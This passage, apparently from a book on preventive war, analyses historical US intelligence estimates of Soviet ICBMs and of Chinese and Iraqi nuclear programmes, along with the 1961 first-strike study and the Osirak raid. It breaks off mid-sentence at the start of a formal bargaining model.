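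The last column of the table uses a later count by the CIA analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, whose essay is also reprinted in Bird and Bird.

| Date of estimate | Forecast of Soviet ICBMs | Launchers counted later |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes between mid-1958 and mid-1959. Capacity for 100 a year after that, and for 500 after two or at most three years | 4 in mid-1960, 38 in mid-1962 |
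| August 1958 | 10 prototypes in 1959. Capacity for 100 in 1960 and for 500 in 1961 or 1962 | 4 in mid-1960 and mid-1961, 38 in mid-1962 |
| February 1960 | Probable launchers: 35 in mid-1960, 140–200 in mid-1961, 350–450 in mid-1963 | 4, 4 and 91 |
| August 1960 | Mid-1961: CIA 150, air force 200, army and navy 50. Mid-1963: 400, 700 and 200 | 4 and 91 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 in mid-1961, 150–300 in mid-1963 | 4 and 91 |
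| September 1961 | 10–25 at once, 75–125 in mid-1963 | 4 in mid-1961, 91 in mid-1963 |

The count for 1960 is slightly uncertain. In the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the former intelligence official Greg Thielmann writes that the first Soviet ICBM entered service in January and that two were deployed at the end of the year. The United States was ahead on either figure. It had its first operational ICBM in September 1959, and Thielmann finds that it never had fewer in service than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

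The estimators were wrong mainly about timing. Their February 1960 forecast was 35 to 50 times too high for mid-1961, but only about four or five times too high for mid-1963. The Soviet Union kept building ICBMs, and by about 1970 it had more than the United States. American estimators underestimated much of that later growth.

### Possible and probable forces

The early figures were capability estimates, which cover what a rival could build rather than what it probably will build. The December 1957 estimate called 500 missiles an arbitrary definition of a substantial force. The August 1958 report added a footnote saying that the numbers were chosen to give some measure of Soviet capacity, not to estimate probable stockpiles.

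Politicians and journalists compared these numbers with American plans, which in 1957 provided for only 24 Atlas missiles in 1960 and 65 in 1961. Thielmann, writing for the Arms Control Association, points out that they were comparing what the Soviet Union might do with what the United States intended to do. In 1959 the defence secretary, Neil McElroy, told Congress that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States.

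McElroy's successor, Thomas Gates, announced in January 1960 that the government would now use forecasts of what the Soviet Union would probably do. Senators suspected a trick to make the missile gap disappear. On 29 January Lyndon Johnson, who chaired the hearing, demanded that the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, explain why the basis for the forecasts had changed.

The confusion between possible and probable forces turned a benchmark into a public alarm, but the first forecast of probable forces was also far too high. Professional estimators expected the Soviet Union to have at least 140 launchers in mid-1961. They had very little evidence of what the Soviet government had decided to build, so they reasoned from what they thought it needed and what its factories could make.

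The estimators calculated how many missiles the Soviets would need to destroy SAC's bases, but the results depended so heavily on assumptions about accuracy and reliability that in August 1960 they stopped trusting them. The range in the February forecast reflected production capacity, from the output of one assembly plant at the low end to that of two at the high end. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) calculated that a single large factory could reach 10–15 missiles a month and produce 200–300 by mid-1961, but the estimators had not identified the factory.

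The design of the first Soviet ICBM, which Americans called the SS-6, was a better clue to Soviet deployment plans. The missile was about twice as bulky as the Atlas and needed rail access, heavy lifting gear and the equivalent of at least five large tank cars of fuel, which could not stay in the rocket for long. This made it a poor weapon, though it was an excellent space launcher. Until 1961, American estimators expected wide deployment because the Soviet Union kept testing the SS-6 and most of the tests succeeded. They eventually concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller missile.

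In the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), the analyst Howard Stoertz argues that intelligence officers would have preferred to give no numbers, but that defence planners needed them. A February 1961 briefing note dictated by Sherman Kent, the head of the estimates office, supports his account. Kent described the evidence on production and deployment as fragmentary and equivocal. He would have liked to "pass over it completely", but did not think he could because the weapon was so dangerous.

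### Boasts and budgets

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the exaggeration. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs, and he later boasted that its factories turned out missiles like sausages. His son recalled asking him why he said such things and being told that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. Khrushchev may have been able to check whether they did. The historian John Prados told the JFK Library audience that Soviet intelligence had recruited William Whalen, an American army colonel with access to the National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs).

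The estimators used Khrushchev's boasts as evidence. In the State Department's text of the 1960 edition of *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, they inferred that factory production was under way from three facts: the time since the first tests, the success of those tests and the higher rate of firing since early 1959. They wrote that these facts together made Khrushchev's claim credible. The same facts would also have fitted a long test programme with very few missiles for the armed forces. Naftali says Soviet records show that Khrushchev decided in late 1959 to shift money towards consumer goods and accept being behind for a while, and that he bluffed to hide the weakness.

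The air force had an interest in a large Soviet missile force, which would justify a large American one. Its intelligence chief, General James Walsh, dissented from the February 1960 estimate and forecast 640 Soviet launchers in mid-1963. Some of the public alarm came from people close to the service. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the company that made the Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was hiding Soviet missile tests. Symington, a former air force secretary who was preparing to run for president, took the complaint to Dulles.

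Self-interest cannot fully explain the overestimates. The CIA had endorsed the early capability figures, and its forecast of 150 for mid-1961 was closer to the air force's 200 than to the true number. The army and navy gave the lowest forecasts, which were more accurate, but they also competed with the air force for money and had their own reasons to play down the threat.

### Different answers from the same evidence

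In 1960 Dulles ordered the agencies to pool their evidence. Working groups reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites, confirmed only one, the test range itself, and judged four others possible. Roland Inlow, Proctor's deputy, calculated that a programme on the scale of the forecasts might need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had found signs of them. Soviet engineers were also testing slowly. An expert panel that advised Dulles had expected a total of 30–40 ICBM tests by July 1959, but there had been only 25 when it met that August.

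The agencies' estimates still differed by hundreds of missiles, so the evidence alone did not produce the overestimate. The air force believed Soviet leaders wanted decisive superiority over the United States, and it took the failure to find launch sites as proof that the Soviets had hidden them well. The army's intelligence chief argued that this failure was itself evidence, and that the August 1960 estimators had exaggerated the Soviet force by disregarding it.

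An unsuccessful search is stronger evidence the more ground it covers. Suppose that 150 launchers stood in groups of eight, making about 19 sites, and that photographs covered a random tenth of the likely areas. The chance of missing every site would be about 14%, which is low enough to weaken the case for 150 launchers but not to rule that number out. If the photographs covered half of the likely areas, the chance would be about one in 500,000.

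British intelligence judged the Soviet ICBM programme more accurately than American intelligence did, using very similar and perhaps the same raw material. Since the British had the same shortage of evidence, this confirms that American assumptions mattered more than the shortage. But British estimates of medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could reach Britain, were relatively poor for most of the period. This suggests that the British had no generally better method, only assumptions that happened to suit ICBMs.

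American estimators made the opposite error with medium-range missiles, expecting too few. In February 1960 they forecast 250 launchers for mid-1961, close to their September 1961 estimate of 250–300, but they expected the number to stop at 250. By March 1963 they estimated that there were about 600 completed launch positions, of which up to half might have been spares. The Soviet Union was building missiles in quantity, but most of them could reach only Europe and other nearby regions. Because American analysts assumed that Soviet planners gave priority to attacking the United States, they overestimated the ICBM force and then underestimated the missiles facing American allies.

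### How satellites closed the gap

The U-2 could photograph only a narrow strip of the Soviet Union on each flight. Eisenhower also stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, because the Soviet government protested and he hoped for an arms agreement. He allowed them to resume as political pressure over the supposed missile gap grew. On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile shot down Francis Gary Powers, whose route would have taken him over suspected ICBM sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya. The flights ended, and the incident helped to wreck a summit meeting in Paris two weeks later.

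That August, the American Corona programme recovered film from a spy satellite for the first time, on its fourteenth attempt. That mission brought back more usable coverage of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The pictures were much less sharp, but because they covered wide areas, they could show where there were no missiles.

In October 1960 a new Soviet missile exploded on its launch pad and killed many people, including the commander of the Soviet missile forces. The explosion helped American analysts gradually work out that a replacement for the SS-6 was coming. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for the United States and Britain, told them that the great Soviet ICBM force was a bluff, but warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles.

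The agencies were slow to abandon their forecasts. Kaplan explains that a few dozen missiles could not support a surprise attack on SAC, so a low count cast doubt on what almost everyone in American intelligence believed about Soviet aims. In June 1961 most of the agencies still thought the Soviets had 50–100 launchers. Within months, officials conceded that this was probably too high in a memorandum that the State Department later published.

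By September analysts had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. If there had been 19 sites, they should have found nine or ten, but they had found five confirmed or possible ones, some still under construction. The air force estimated about 50 launchers, while the other agencies agreed on 10–25. Their forecast of 75–125 for mid-1963 proved accurate, because they could now see which sites were under construction and estimate how long they would take to finish.

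### Why the forecasts led to a build-up

American leaders answered the forecast of Soviet superiority with more weapons. According to Bird and Bird, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at the same time after Sputnik. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and sped up the Polaris submarine and Minuteman ICBM programmes soon after he took office.

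The forecast gave little reason for preventive war, even to those who believed it. In February 1960, the estimators thought the Soviet Union's best opportunity would come in 1961, when its missiles could threaten SAC's unprotected bases. After that, American missiles in protected sites would enter service in growing numbers, and the Soviet Union would need many more missiles to destroy them. If American leaders expected a short period of danger followed by recovery, their best course was to shorten that period and get through it.

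The overestimate made the future look more threatening, but it also made an attack look more dangerous, because it exaggerated the missiles the Soviet Union already had as well as those it would build. The February 1960 estimators believed that Soviet ICBMs would gravely threaten the main American cities by the end of the year. A president who accepted that would expect devastating retaliation for any first strike, which was a reason not to launch one.

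The American missile build-up continued after the forecast of a missile gap was found to be wrong. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, and the intelligence agencies agreed by September. McNamara nevertheless later settled on a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The overestimate gave the expansion its early momentum and made it popular, but pressure from the air force and Congress, and the wish for a force that could survive any attack, kept it going.

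### The first-strike study of 1961

The missile gap disappeared from American estimates during a crisis over Berlin. In June 1961 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to accept a settlement that would have ended their rights in the city, and in August East Germany began to build the Berlin Wall. Western armies were too weak to keep the roads to Berlin open by force if the Soviet army opposed them. The main American plan for nuclear war called for an all-out attack on the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe with thousands of weapons. The attack would have killed more than half of the Soviet population.

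Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, and Henry Rowen of the Defense Department looked for a smaller option. On 5 September Kaysen sent a study to General Maxwell Taylor, the president's military adviser. It outlined a surprise attack by about 55 bombers on 88 aiming points, chiefly the bases of Soviet long-range bombers and the few ICBM sites. The bombers would fly in low and in small numbers so that Soviet radar might not give warning. Kaysen estimated that fewer than a million Soviet citizens would die and that the plan had a fair chance of substantial success.

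No one could have seriously proposed such an attack while the Soviet Union seemed to have 150 ICBMs. Weapons and Warfare reports that by the summer of 1961 American officials had also learned from new intelligence that Soviet submarines were stuck in port, early-warning coverage had gaps and too few bombers were on alert. In the bargaining model, when a state's current odds of winning improve in this way, a smaller shift in power is enough to justify war.

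The study was a plan for a war over Berlin that might already have begun, and Kaysen did not propose it as a way to stop Soviet growth. But the intelligence agencies' September estimate would also have supported a case for preventive war. The agencies expected Soviet ICBM strength to stay low until the second half of 1962 and then grow to several times that level by mid-1963. American leaders therefore had an accurate forecast of a large shift in power, and their rival was unusually weak for about a year.

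Kennedy took the option seriously enough to ask his commanders on 19 September whether the United States could achieve surprise if it chose to escalate a conflict over Berlin. The next day General Thomas Power, who commanded SAC, told him that the Soviet Union was hiding many more missiles than the photographs showed. Power also argued that the United States should strike first if general war was inevitable. He still believed in the missile gap, so the discovery of Soviet weakness was not the only possible reason to advise a first strike.

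The main objection was that some Soviet weapons would survive, and a single one could destroy an American city. Attackers with a 90% chance of destroying each ICBM launcher would destroy all of them about 35% of the time if there were 10, but only about 7% of the time if there were 25. The September estimators also allowed for sites they had not found, and noted that bombers and submarines made up most of the Soviet force that could reach the United States.

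Western Europe was in much greater danger. The Soviet Union had 250–300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of America's allies. Analysts were, if anything, more certain about the medium-range missiles after the correction that reduced their ICBM estimate. Even if an attack destroyed nine out of ten launchers, 25–30 would remain, so a war to defend West Berlin could have destroyed West Germany.

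Kennedy's advisers disagreed about whether such a war could be won in any useful sense. At a meeting on 10 October, Paul Nitze, by then a senior defence official, argued that the side that struck first might come out ahead, while McNamara thought that neither side could be sure of winning. Others objected on moral grounds. Kennedy's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, was furious that Kaysen had worked on the plan at all. Kennedy never had to choose, because Khrushchev dropped his deadline on 17 October and the roads to West Berlin stayed open. His restraint would be stronger evidence if Soviet troops had closed the roads.

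On 21 October McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, announced publicly that after a surprise attack American nuclear forces could strike back with at least as much as the Soviet Union could deliver by striking first. The speech ended Khrushchev's bluff by showing him that the United States knew how weak his ICBM force was. Soviet leaders had already feared an American attack while they were hiding that weakness. The following year Khrushchev sent medium-range missiles to Cuba, from which they could reach American cities. Many historians think he did so partly to make up for his shortage of ICBMs.

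## Estimates of Chinese and Iraqi nuclear programmes, 1963–2003

The satellites that disproved the missile gap also photographed China, where Mao Zedong had ordered a nuclear weapons programme in January 1955. American analysts found the main sites but misunderstood the work at two of them. Presidents Kennedy and Johnson considered attacking the sites but did not, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. In Iraq, fear of a future bomb did lead to attacks. Israel destroyed a reactor there in 1981, and the United States invaded in 2003 after its intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

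### The wrong kind of bomb

A country can make a simple atomic bomb from plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms inside a nuclear reactor, and chemists extract it from the used fuel. To enrich uranium, engineers raise the share of a rare form, U-235, from under 1% to about 90%. The four existing nuclear powers had all used plutonium in their first tests, and American analysts expected China to do the same.

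Their forecasts of the date appear in Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000) and in a later collection of documents, Burr's *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (2014).

| Date of estimate | Expected date of the first Chinese test |
|---|---|
| December 1960 | Most probably 1963 |
| April 1962 | Early 1963 if all went well, but probably after 1963, perhaps by several years |
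| December 1962 (draft) | Possibly 1963, more likely some years later. Air force dissent: 1963 or 1964 |
| July 1963 | Early 1964 at best, late 1964 or 1965 with normal difficulties |
| 26 August 1964 | After the end of 1964 |
| 15 October 1964 | Within six to eight months |

In March 1963 a Taiwanese pilot in an American U-2 photographed a heavily guarded complex at Baotou, in Inner Mongolia. It looked like a French plutonium plant, and analysts decided that it contained a small reactor. That July, the estimate *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963) used this conclusion to calculate when China could first have a plutonium device. The analysts judged that the reactor could not have started before early 1962. The fuel would need a year inside it, and the Chinese would need another nine to twelve months to cool the fuel, extract the plutonium and build a device. The analysts therefore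 put the earliest possible date at early 1964.

Baotou had no reactor. Its plant processed uranium, and the material for the first bomb came from Lanzhou, where a gaseous diffusion plant enriched uranium by pumping it as a gas through a long series of porous barriers. The analysts knew about Lanzhou but thought its main building had at most half the floor space needed to produce weapon-grade uranium, and they could see only two of the 38 transformers they expected. They concluded that the plant could not produce weapon-grade uranium before 1966 and probably would not until 1968 or 1969, but it did so in January 1964. Analysts had also relied on floor space when they overestimated Soviet bomber production.

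In August 1964 satellite photographs showed a 325-foot tower at Lop Nur, in western China. CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964) identified the location as a nuclear test site that could be ready in about two months. But the analysts now believed that the reactor they suspected of producing bomb material had started no earlier than late 1963, and that a test would take at least eighteen months more. They concluded that China could not test before mid-1965 unless it had another source of material. They admitted that it was odd to prepare a site without a bomb, but suggested that the Chinese were allowing extra time because Lop Nur was so remote.

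The tower should have made the analysts doubt their assumption about plutonium. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose they gave a 10% chance that China had another source of fissile material. Suppose also that the site would look this advanced 90% of the time if China nearly had a bomb, and 20% of the time if it did not. The photographs should then have raised their estimate from 10% to 33%. They should still have expected a test after the end of the year, but with less confidence.

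Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, doubted that the Chinese would put up a test tower unless they were about to use it. An agent had reported that Premier Zhou Enlai told the leader of Mali to expect a test in October. Two nuclear advisers, Albert and Richard Latter, told the CIA that it was wrong to assume that China's bomb would use plutonium. On 29 September the State Department announced that China might test soon.

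China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. American aircraft collected debris from the cloud, and four days later Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, told the Cabinet that the device had contained U-235. His diary, which appears in Burr and Richelson's *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (2001), records the surprise at this finding. In early November State Department analysts still did not know where the uranium had come from. In December a U-2 with an infrared camera confirmed that the Lanzhou enrichment plant was running.

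The July 1963 forecast of "late 1964 or 1965" included the right date for the test, but the analysts had based it on the estimated start date of a reactor that did not exist. When they later revised that start date, their forecast became less accurate.

### Proposals to attack the Chinese programme

Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb more than most of his analysts did. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the CIA's director that the president thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable". Kennedy hoped that the Soviet Union, which had quarrelled with China and withdrawn its nuclear help, might join in stopping the programme or at least accept American action against it.

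In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests, from propaganda to a blockade, sabotage, air attacks on the nuclear plants and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, a hawk, forwarded the study but called overt force unrealistic unless the Soviet Union cooperated. According to Burr's documents, the head of the arms control agency suggested at a White House meeting in June that the Chinese could be handled with Soviet help, "even if it required an accidental drop on their facilities".

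In July Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to ask whether Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested. He said that countries without nuclear weapons shouted the loudest and that China would become more restrained once it had them.

The Americans then looked at acting without him. The Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs to plan a conventional air attack. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, son of Taiwan's ruler, offered commandos. Kennedy asked him whether 300 to 500 men could reach a place as distant as Baotou without being shot down. He wanted to avoid another Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 landing in Cuba, but the two governments agreed to study the idea. The Joint Chiefs finished their plan in December. It needed so many flights that they proposed studying a nuclear attack as well.

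A successful raid on Baotou would have hit the wrong target, because a research institute near Beijing was producing the uranium compound that Lanzhou needed. The raid might still have disrupted later supplies of uranium. American planners did not want to attack a radioactive reactor, so they also wanted to know whether the one at Baotou was running. That autumn a Taiwanese crew tried and failed to fly an infrared camera over the site to find out.

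### The case that a Chinese bomb would change little

Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, made the main argument against an attack. He opened *A Chinese Communist Nuclear Detonation and Nuclear Capability* (1963) by arguing that Chinese nuclear weapons would not alter the military balance in Asia "for the indefinite future". He reasoned that American forces could destroy China as a modern state, while China would be unable to reach the United States for many years. Having a few vulnerable bombers and missiles might make Chinese leaders more cautious, because these weapons would give American forces a reason to strike the mainland in a crisis. The weapons' only direct military use would be to deter an attack on China.

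In terms of the bargaining model, Johnson argued that the power shift would be small. He did not deny that a bomb would help China politically. It could frighten neighbours into accommodating Beijing and tempt India to build its own. He thought the United States could deal with these effects by reassuring its allies and keeping strong conventional forces in the region.

Johnson's second study, *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action Against the Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities*, finished in April 1964, dealt with the attack itself. Johnson (1964) estimated that a strike would put the plants out of operation for "perhaps four to five" years at best. The United States would then have to decide whether to attack again under worse conditions. Analysts might also have missed some sites, so China could test a bomb anyway and make the attack look futile. Johnson thought covert action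 was the most politically feasible option, but China might retaliate against Taiwan.

He was more right about this than he knew. His list of known targets included only Baotou and Lanzhou, which he described as "incomplete". By then Lanzhou had been producing weapon-grade uranium for three months. That same month, a plant at Jiuquan that was not on his list made the first nuclear components for the bomb. Bombing both known sites in the summer of 1964 would probably not have prevented the October test.

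Some officials questioned Johnson's analysis. Bundy and a colleague complained that a summary of his work "defused the issue too much". After the test, George Rathjens of the arms control agency objected that losing two or three of their largest cities would hurt the United States more than China, so even a small Chinese force might restrain Washington. He also thought Johnson had neglected the benefit of discouraging other countries from building bombs. A Pentagon office warned that by 1980 any serious conflict with China might kill 100 million Americans.

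On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson accepted his advisers' view that it was better to let China's nuclear test happen than to attack without provocation. They left open the options of attacking if the United States and China were already fighting, and of approaching Moscow again. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador told Bundy that he took a Chinese bomb for granted.

The forecast of the test date had little to do with this decision. The president's advisers knew a test might be close, and the official estimate that it would probably come the next year was, if anything, a reason to wait. Burr thinks Robert Johnson's study may have been influential. He and Richelson found no proof that the president read it, but a short summary did reach him. The president was also running for election as the peace candidate, and he wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam.

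China's later conduct mostly supports the cautious forecast. It did not use its bomb to threaten its neighbours into submission or begin a series of invasions. It did still use force, as when Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet border patrol in March 1969. The fear that other countries would also develop nuclear weapons was better founded. India developed a nuclear device partly because China had the bomb, and tested it in 1974.

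### The Osirak raid

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin's government believed that the reactor served a secret weapons programme and that Iraq could have several bombs by the mid-1980s. It expected the reactor to start up within weeks or months. Israel feared that bombing it after that would release radioactivity, as the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* explains.

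Israel's deadline therefore depended more on when the reactor would start up than on when Iraq could complete a bomb. Israel was losing the chance to attack with acceptable consequences, although it estimated that the weapon was still years away. The start-up date was also much easier to predict, because Iraq had bought the reactor openly and French engineers were building it. Some Israeli officials disagreed with Begin's conclusion. The heads of Mossad and military intelligence both opposed the raid, which took place three weeks before an election.

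Later evidence suggests that the forecast of a bomb was much too early. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* summarises research by the Norwegian scholar Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, based on Iraqi sources that became available after 2003. She found that Iraq's nuclear work was drifting in 1981, with no consistent political push for a weapon, and that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for one. The political scientist Dan Reiter reached a similar view of the reactor in 2005. He added that France would probably have cut off the fuel if Iraq had been caught misusing it.

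Both also concluded that the raid increased Saddam Hussein's commitment to a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer wrote in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, and that within ten years Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear capability. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said that the programme's staff grew from 400 to 7,000 after the raid. Hamza is a weak witness, since he told the US Senate in 2002 that Iraq could have enough uranium for three bombs by 2005.

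Some of the same evidence helps defenders of the raid. Braut-Hegghammer accepts that the raid forced Iraq to turn to uranium enrichment, a harder and slower route to a bomb. Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War stopped the programme in 1991. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during that war, later thanked the man who had commanded Israel's air force in 1981 for making his job easier. Saddam's private remarks also support Israel's view of his aims. Hal Brands and David Palkki, who studied captured Iraqi recordings and documents, found that from the late 1970s he hoped a bomb would let Arab armies fight a conventional war against Israel without fear of nuclear retaliation.

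So Begin seems to have understood what Saddam wanted better than what Osirak could do. Saddam wanted a bomb and might eventually have started a weapons programme even if Israel had not attacked, especially as Iraq had been at war with Iran since September 1980. But Iraq organised thousands of people to build a bomb only after the raid. The evidence therefore favours Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer on the raid's effect, though nobody can know how far Iraq would have got by 1991 without it.

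The raid also made the programme harder to monitor, because inspectors could visit a French reactor but Iraq did not tell them about its new enrichment plants. The Belfer Center's policy brief on Braut-Hegghammer's work, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, warns that such strikes can drive a programme underground and create a false sense of security. American estimates of Iraq's programme before 1991 fit that warning.

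### What inspectors found in 1991

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, American analysts generally thought Iraq was at least five years from a bomb. That November, President George H. W. Bush told American troops that people who measured the timetable in years might be seriously underestimating the danger. Bush was trying to win support for a war, but his warning was more accurate than the analysts' estimates.

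The coalition began bombing Iraq in January 1991 with two nuclear sites on its target list, according to the *Gulf War Air Power Survey*, the US Air Force's official study. United Nations inspectors later found more than twenty. The programme's size and progress surprised them, according to The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. Experts who studied the programme afterwards disagreed about how close Iraq had come to building a nuclear weapon, but many thought it had needed only another one to three years.

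Iraq had relied mainly on calutrons, machines that use large magnets to enrich uranium. The United States had built them during the Second World War and then given them up as inefficient. Western governments were watching for purchases of centrifuge parts, because centrifuges (fast-spinning cylinders) were the more modern enrichment method. As with China, analysts had concentrated on the method they expected the country to use.

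Iraq then made the mistake harder to forget by hiding equipment from the inspectors and admitting its activities only when they found evidence. In August 1995 Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. The Iraqi government then handed over a huge number of documents and admitted that in 1990 it had begun a rushed attempt to make one bomb from reactor fuel. Kamel also told inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons, but Western governments paid more attention to what Iraq had concealed.

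### The estimate of 2002

American intelligence agencies lost their best source of information on Iraq when the inspectors left in December 1998. In October 2002 the agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), which they had written in less than three weeks at the request of senators. Most of them judged that Iraq had begun to rebuild its nuclear programme at about the time the inspectors left. They expected that Iraq, if nobody stopped it, would probably have a weapon by the end of the decade, with 2007 to 2009 the likely date, or within a year if it could buy bomb material abroad.

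US intelligence agencies' main evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme was its attempt to buy up to 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes. CIA analysts thought the tubes were for centrifuges. The Energy Department, whose laboratories knew most about centrifuges, thought they were probably for something else, and pointed out that Iraq had used identical tubes in artillery rockets. It still agreed, on other grounds, that the programme had restarted. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on both points, saying that the evidence did not show an organised effort to build a bomb.

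After the invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and questioned its scientists and leaders. Charles Duelfer's report of September 2004 concluded that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and made no concerted effort to restart it, and that Iraq's ability to do so had declined every year. It also concluded that the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were most probably for rockets. Duelfer found that Saddam wanted to recover his weapons programmes once sanctions ended, so the intelligence agencies had been roughly right about his ambition, though wrong about what his government was doing.

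In March 2005, a presidential commission led by the former senator Charles Robb and the judge Laurence Silberman reported that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons. It traced much of the error to 1991. Analysts who had missed a large hidden programme were determined not to miss another. They assumed that Iraq was hiding something and in effect asked for proof that it had no programme. When they found little evidence of one, they took this as a sign that Iraqi concealment was working. The US Air Force had reasoned the same way about the missing Soviet missile sites in 1960.

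The lesson of 1991 was reasonable up to a point. Iraq had deceived inspectors, and Saddam encouraged some doubt about his weapons to deter Iran, which made it hard for him to prove that he had disarmed. One formal explanation of the war centres on this problem. But the analysts were wrong to compare the Iraq of the 1990s with the Iraq of the 1980s. In the 1980s it had plenty of money and few inspectors looking for secret plants, whereas in the 1990s it had sanctions, wrecked factories and years of intrusive inspections. Its history of deception was a reason to search harder, but could not show that it had resumed work.

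### What the leaders wanted

The estimate did not recommend a war. The analysts judged that Iraq would probably need several years to build a nuclear weapon on its own, and they thought Saddam was avoiding attacks on American territory for the time being. They considered him more likely to attempt such an attack if he believed an American invasion was about to destroy his government.

The move towards war began before the American intelligence agencies finished their estimate. In July 2002 the head of British intelligence returned from Washington and reported, according to minutes that later leaked, that the Americans now saw military action as inevitable. Vice-President Cheney said in a speech on 26 August, more than a month before the estimate was complete, that many in the government were convinced Saddam would have nuclear weapons fairly soon. Paul Pillar, who oversaw American intelligence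 analysis on the Middle East, wrote in 2006 that the administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made.

The Robb-Silberman commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements, though it accepted that the atmosphere did not encourage doubt. The president had not asked it to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence. The analysts could have made an honest mistake that their leaders welcomed.

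Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and their findings early the next year gave the leaders a chance to change their minds. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, director of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the UN Security Council that the inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme and that the tubes were unlikely to be for centrifuges. Nine days later Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong and that the IAEA had consistently underestimated Iraq. He used the failure before 1991 to dismiss the best evidence available in 2003, and the invasion began that week.

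The NIE probably mattered more to the politics of the war than to the president's choice. Congress authorised force within two weeks of receiving it. An accurate estimate would have weakened the strongest argument for acting soon, which was the fear of an Iraqi bomb. But the administration had other reasons to remove Saddam, and it did not treat the inspectors' findings as a reason to wait.

### The wider record of nuclear estimates

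The best-known American misjudgement of a nuclear programme is that of Iraq's in 2002. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery set out to catalogue such errors in a conference paper, *Misunderestimation* (2006), which describes overestimates of some countries' progress and underestimates of others'. *Weapons grade*, an article by Koch about Montgomery's work, reports that he saw the missing Iraqi weapons as part of a decades-old pattern of overestimating nuclear threats. Montgomery and Adam Mount published a fuller study, *Misestimation*, in 2014.

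One reason analysts overestimated nuclear programmes is that they judged a country by what it could build, a habit that had also inflated the missile forecasts. Many countries with the industry to make a bomb never tried, and others started and stopped.

The large underestimates in this history concerned governments that had decided to build a bomb and were hiding the work. American analysts predicted dates four years too late for the Soviet bomb and at least two years too late for Chinese enriched uranium, and before 1991 they missed most of Iraq's programme. North Korea may be another example. Good Authority discusses a *New York Times* report that officials told President Trump he would have at least four years to slow or stop North Korea's development of a missile able to reach an American city. The country tested missiles with that range in 2017, his first year in office.

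The balance between the two kinds of error depends partly on what one counts. A study that scored only the test date would record the July 1963 estimate of China as a success. But the errors about the reactor and the enriched uranium would have mattered more to a government considering an attack, because they concerned which buildings to bomb and how much time was left.

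## When a rival's arming cannot be seen

In March 2003 the United States went to war over an Iraqi nuclear programme that did not exist. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that a government can judge the odds correctly and still attack a state that is not arming, because it cannot see what the other side is doing and is afraid to wait. Their explanation differs from the simplest one, which is that American intelligence was wrong.

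The basic condition for war takes the power shift as given. Debs and Monteiro object that most large and rapid shifts come from military investment, which a state can decide against if it expects the investment to provoke an attack.

### Who moves, and what each side knows

The model has two periods, each with a prize worth 1 to divide. The rising state, which Debs and Monteiro call the target, moves first. It can spend *k* on new weapons that will be ready only in the second period. The declining state cannot observe this choice, but it receives a signal that reveals an investment with probability *s* and never gives a false alarm.

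The declining state then either attacks, which stops any weapons programme, or offers a division of the prize. If it keeps the peace and its rival has invested in weapons, it faces a stronger rival in the second period and has to offer more.

Two quantities decide what happens. Let *w* be the share that the rising state could expect from a war without the new weapons, *w*′ the share it could expect with them, and *v* the share that the declining state could expect from a war now. Then

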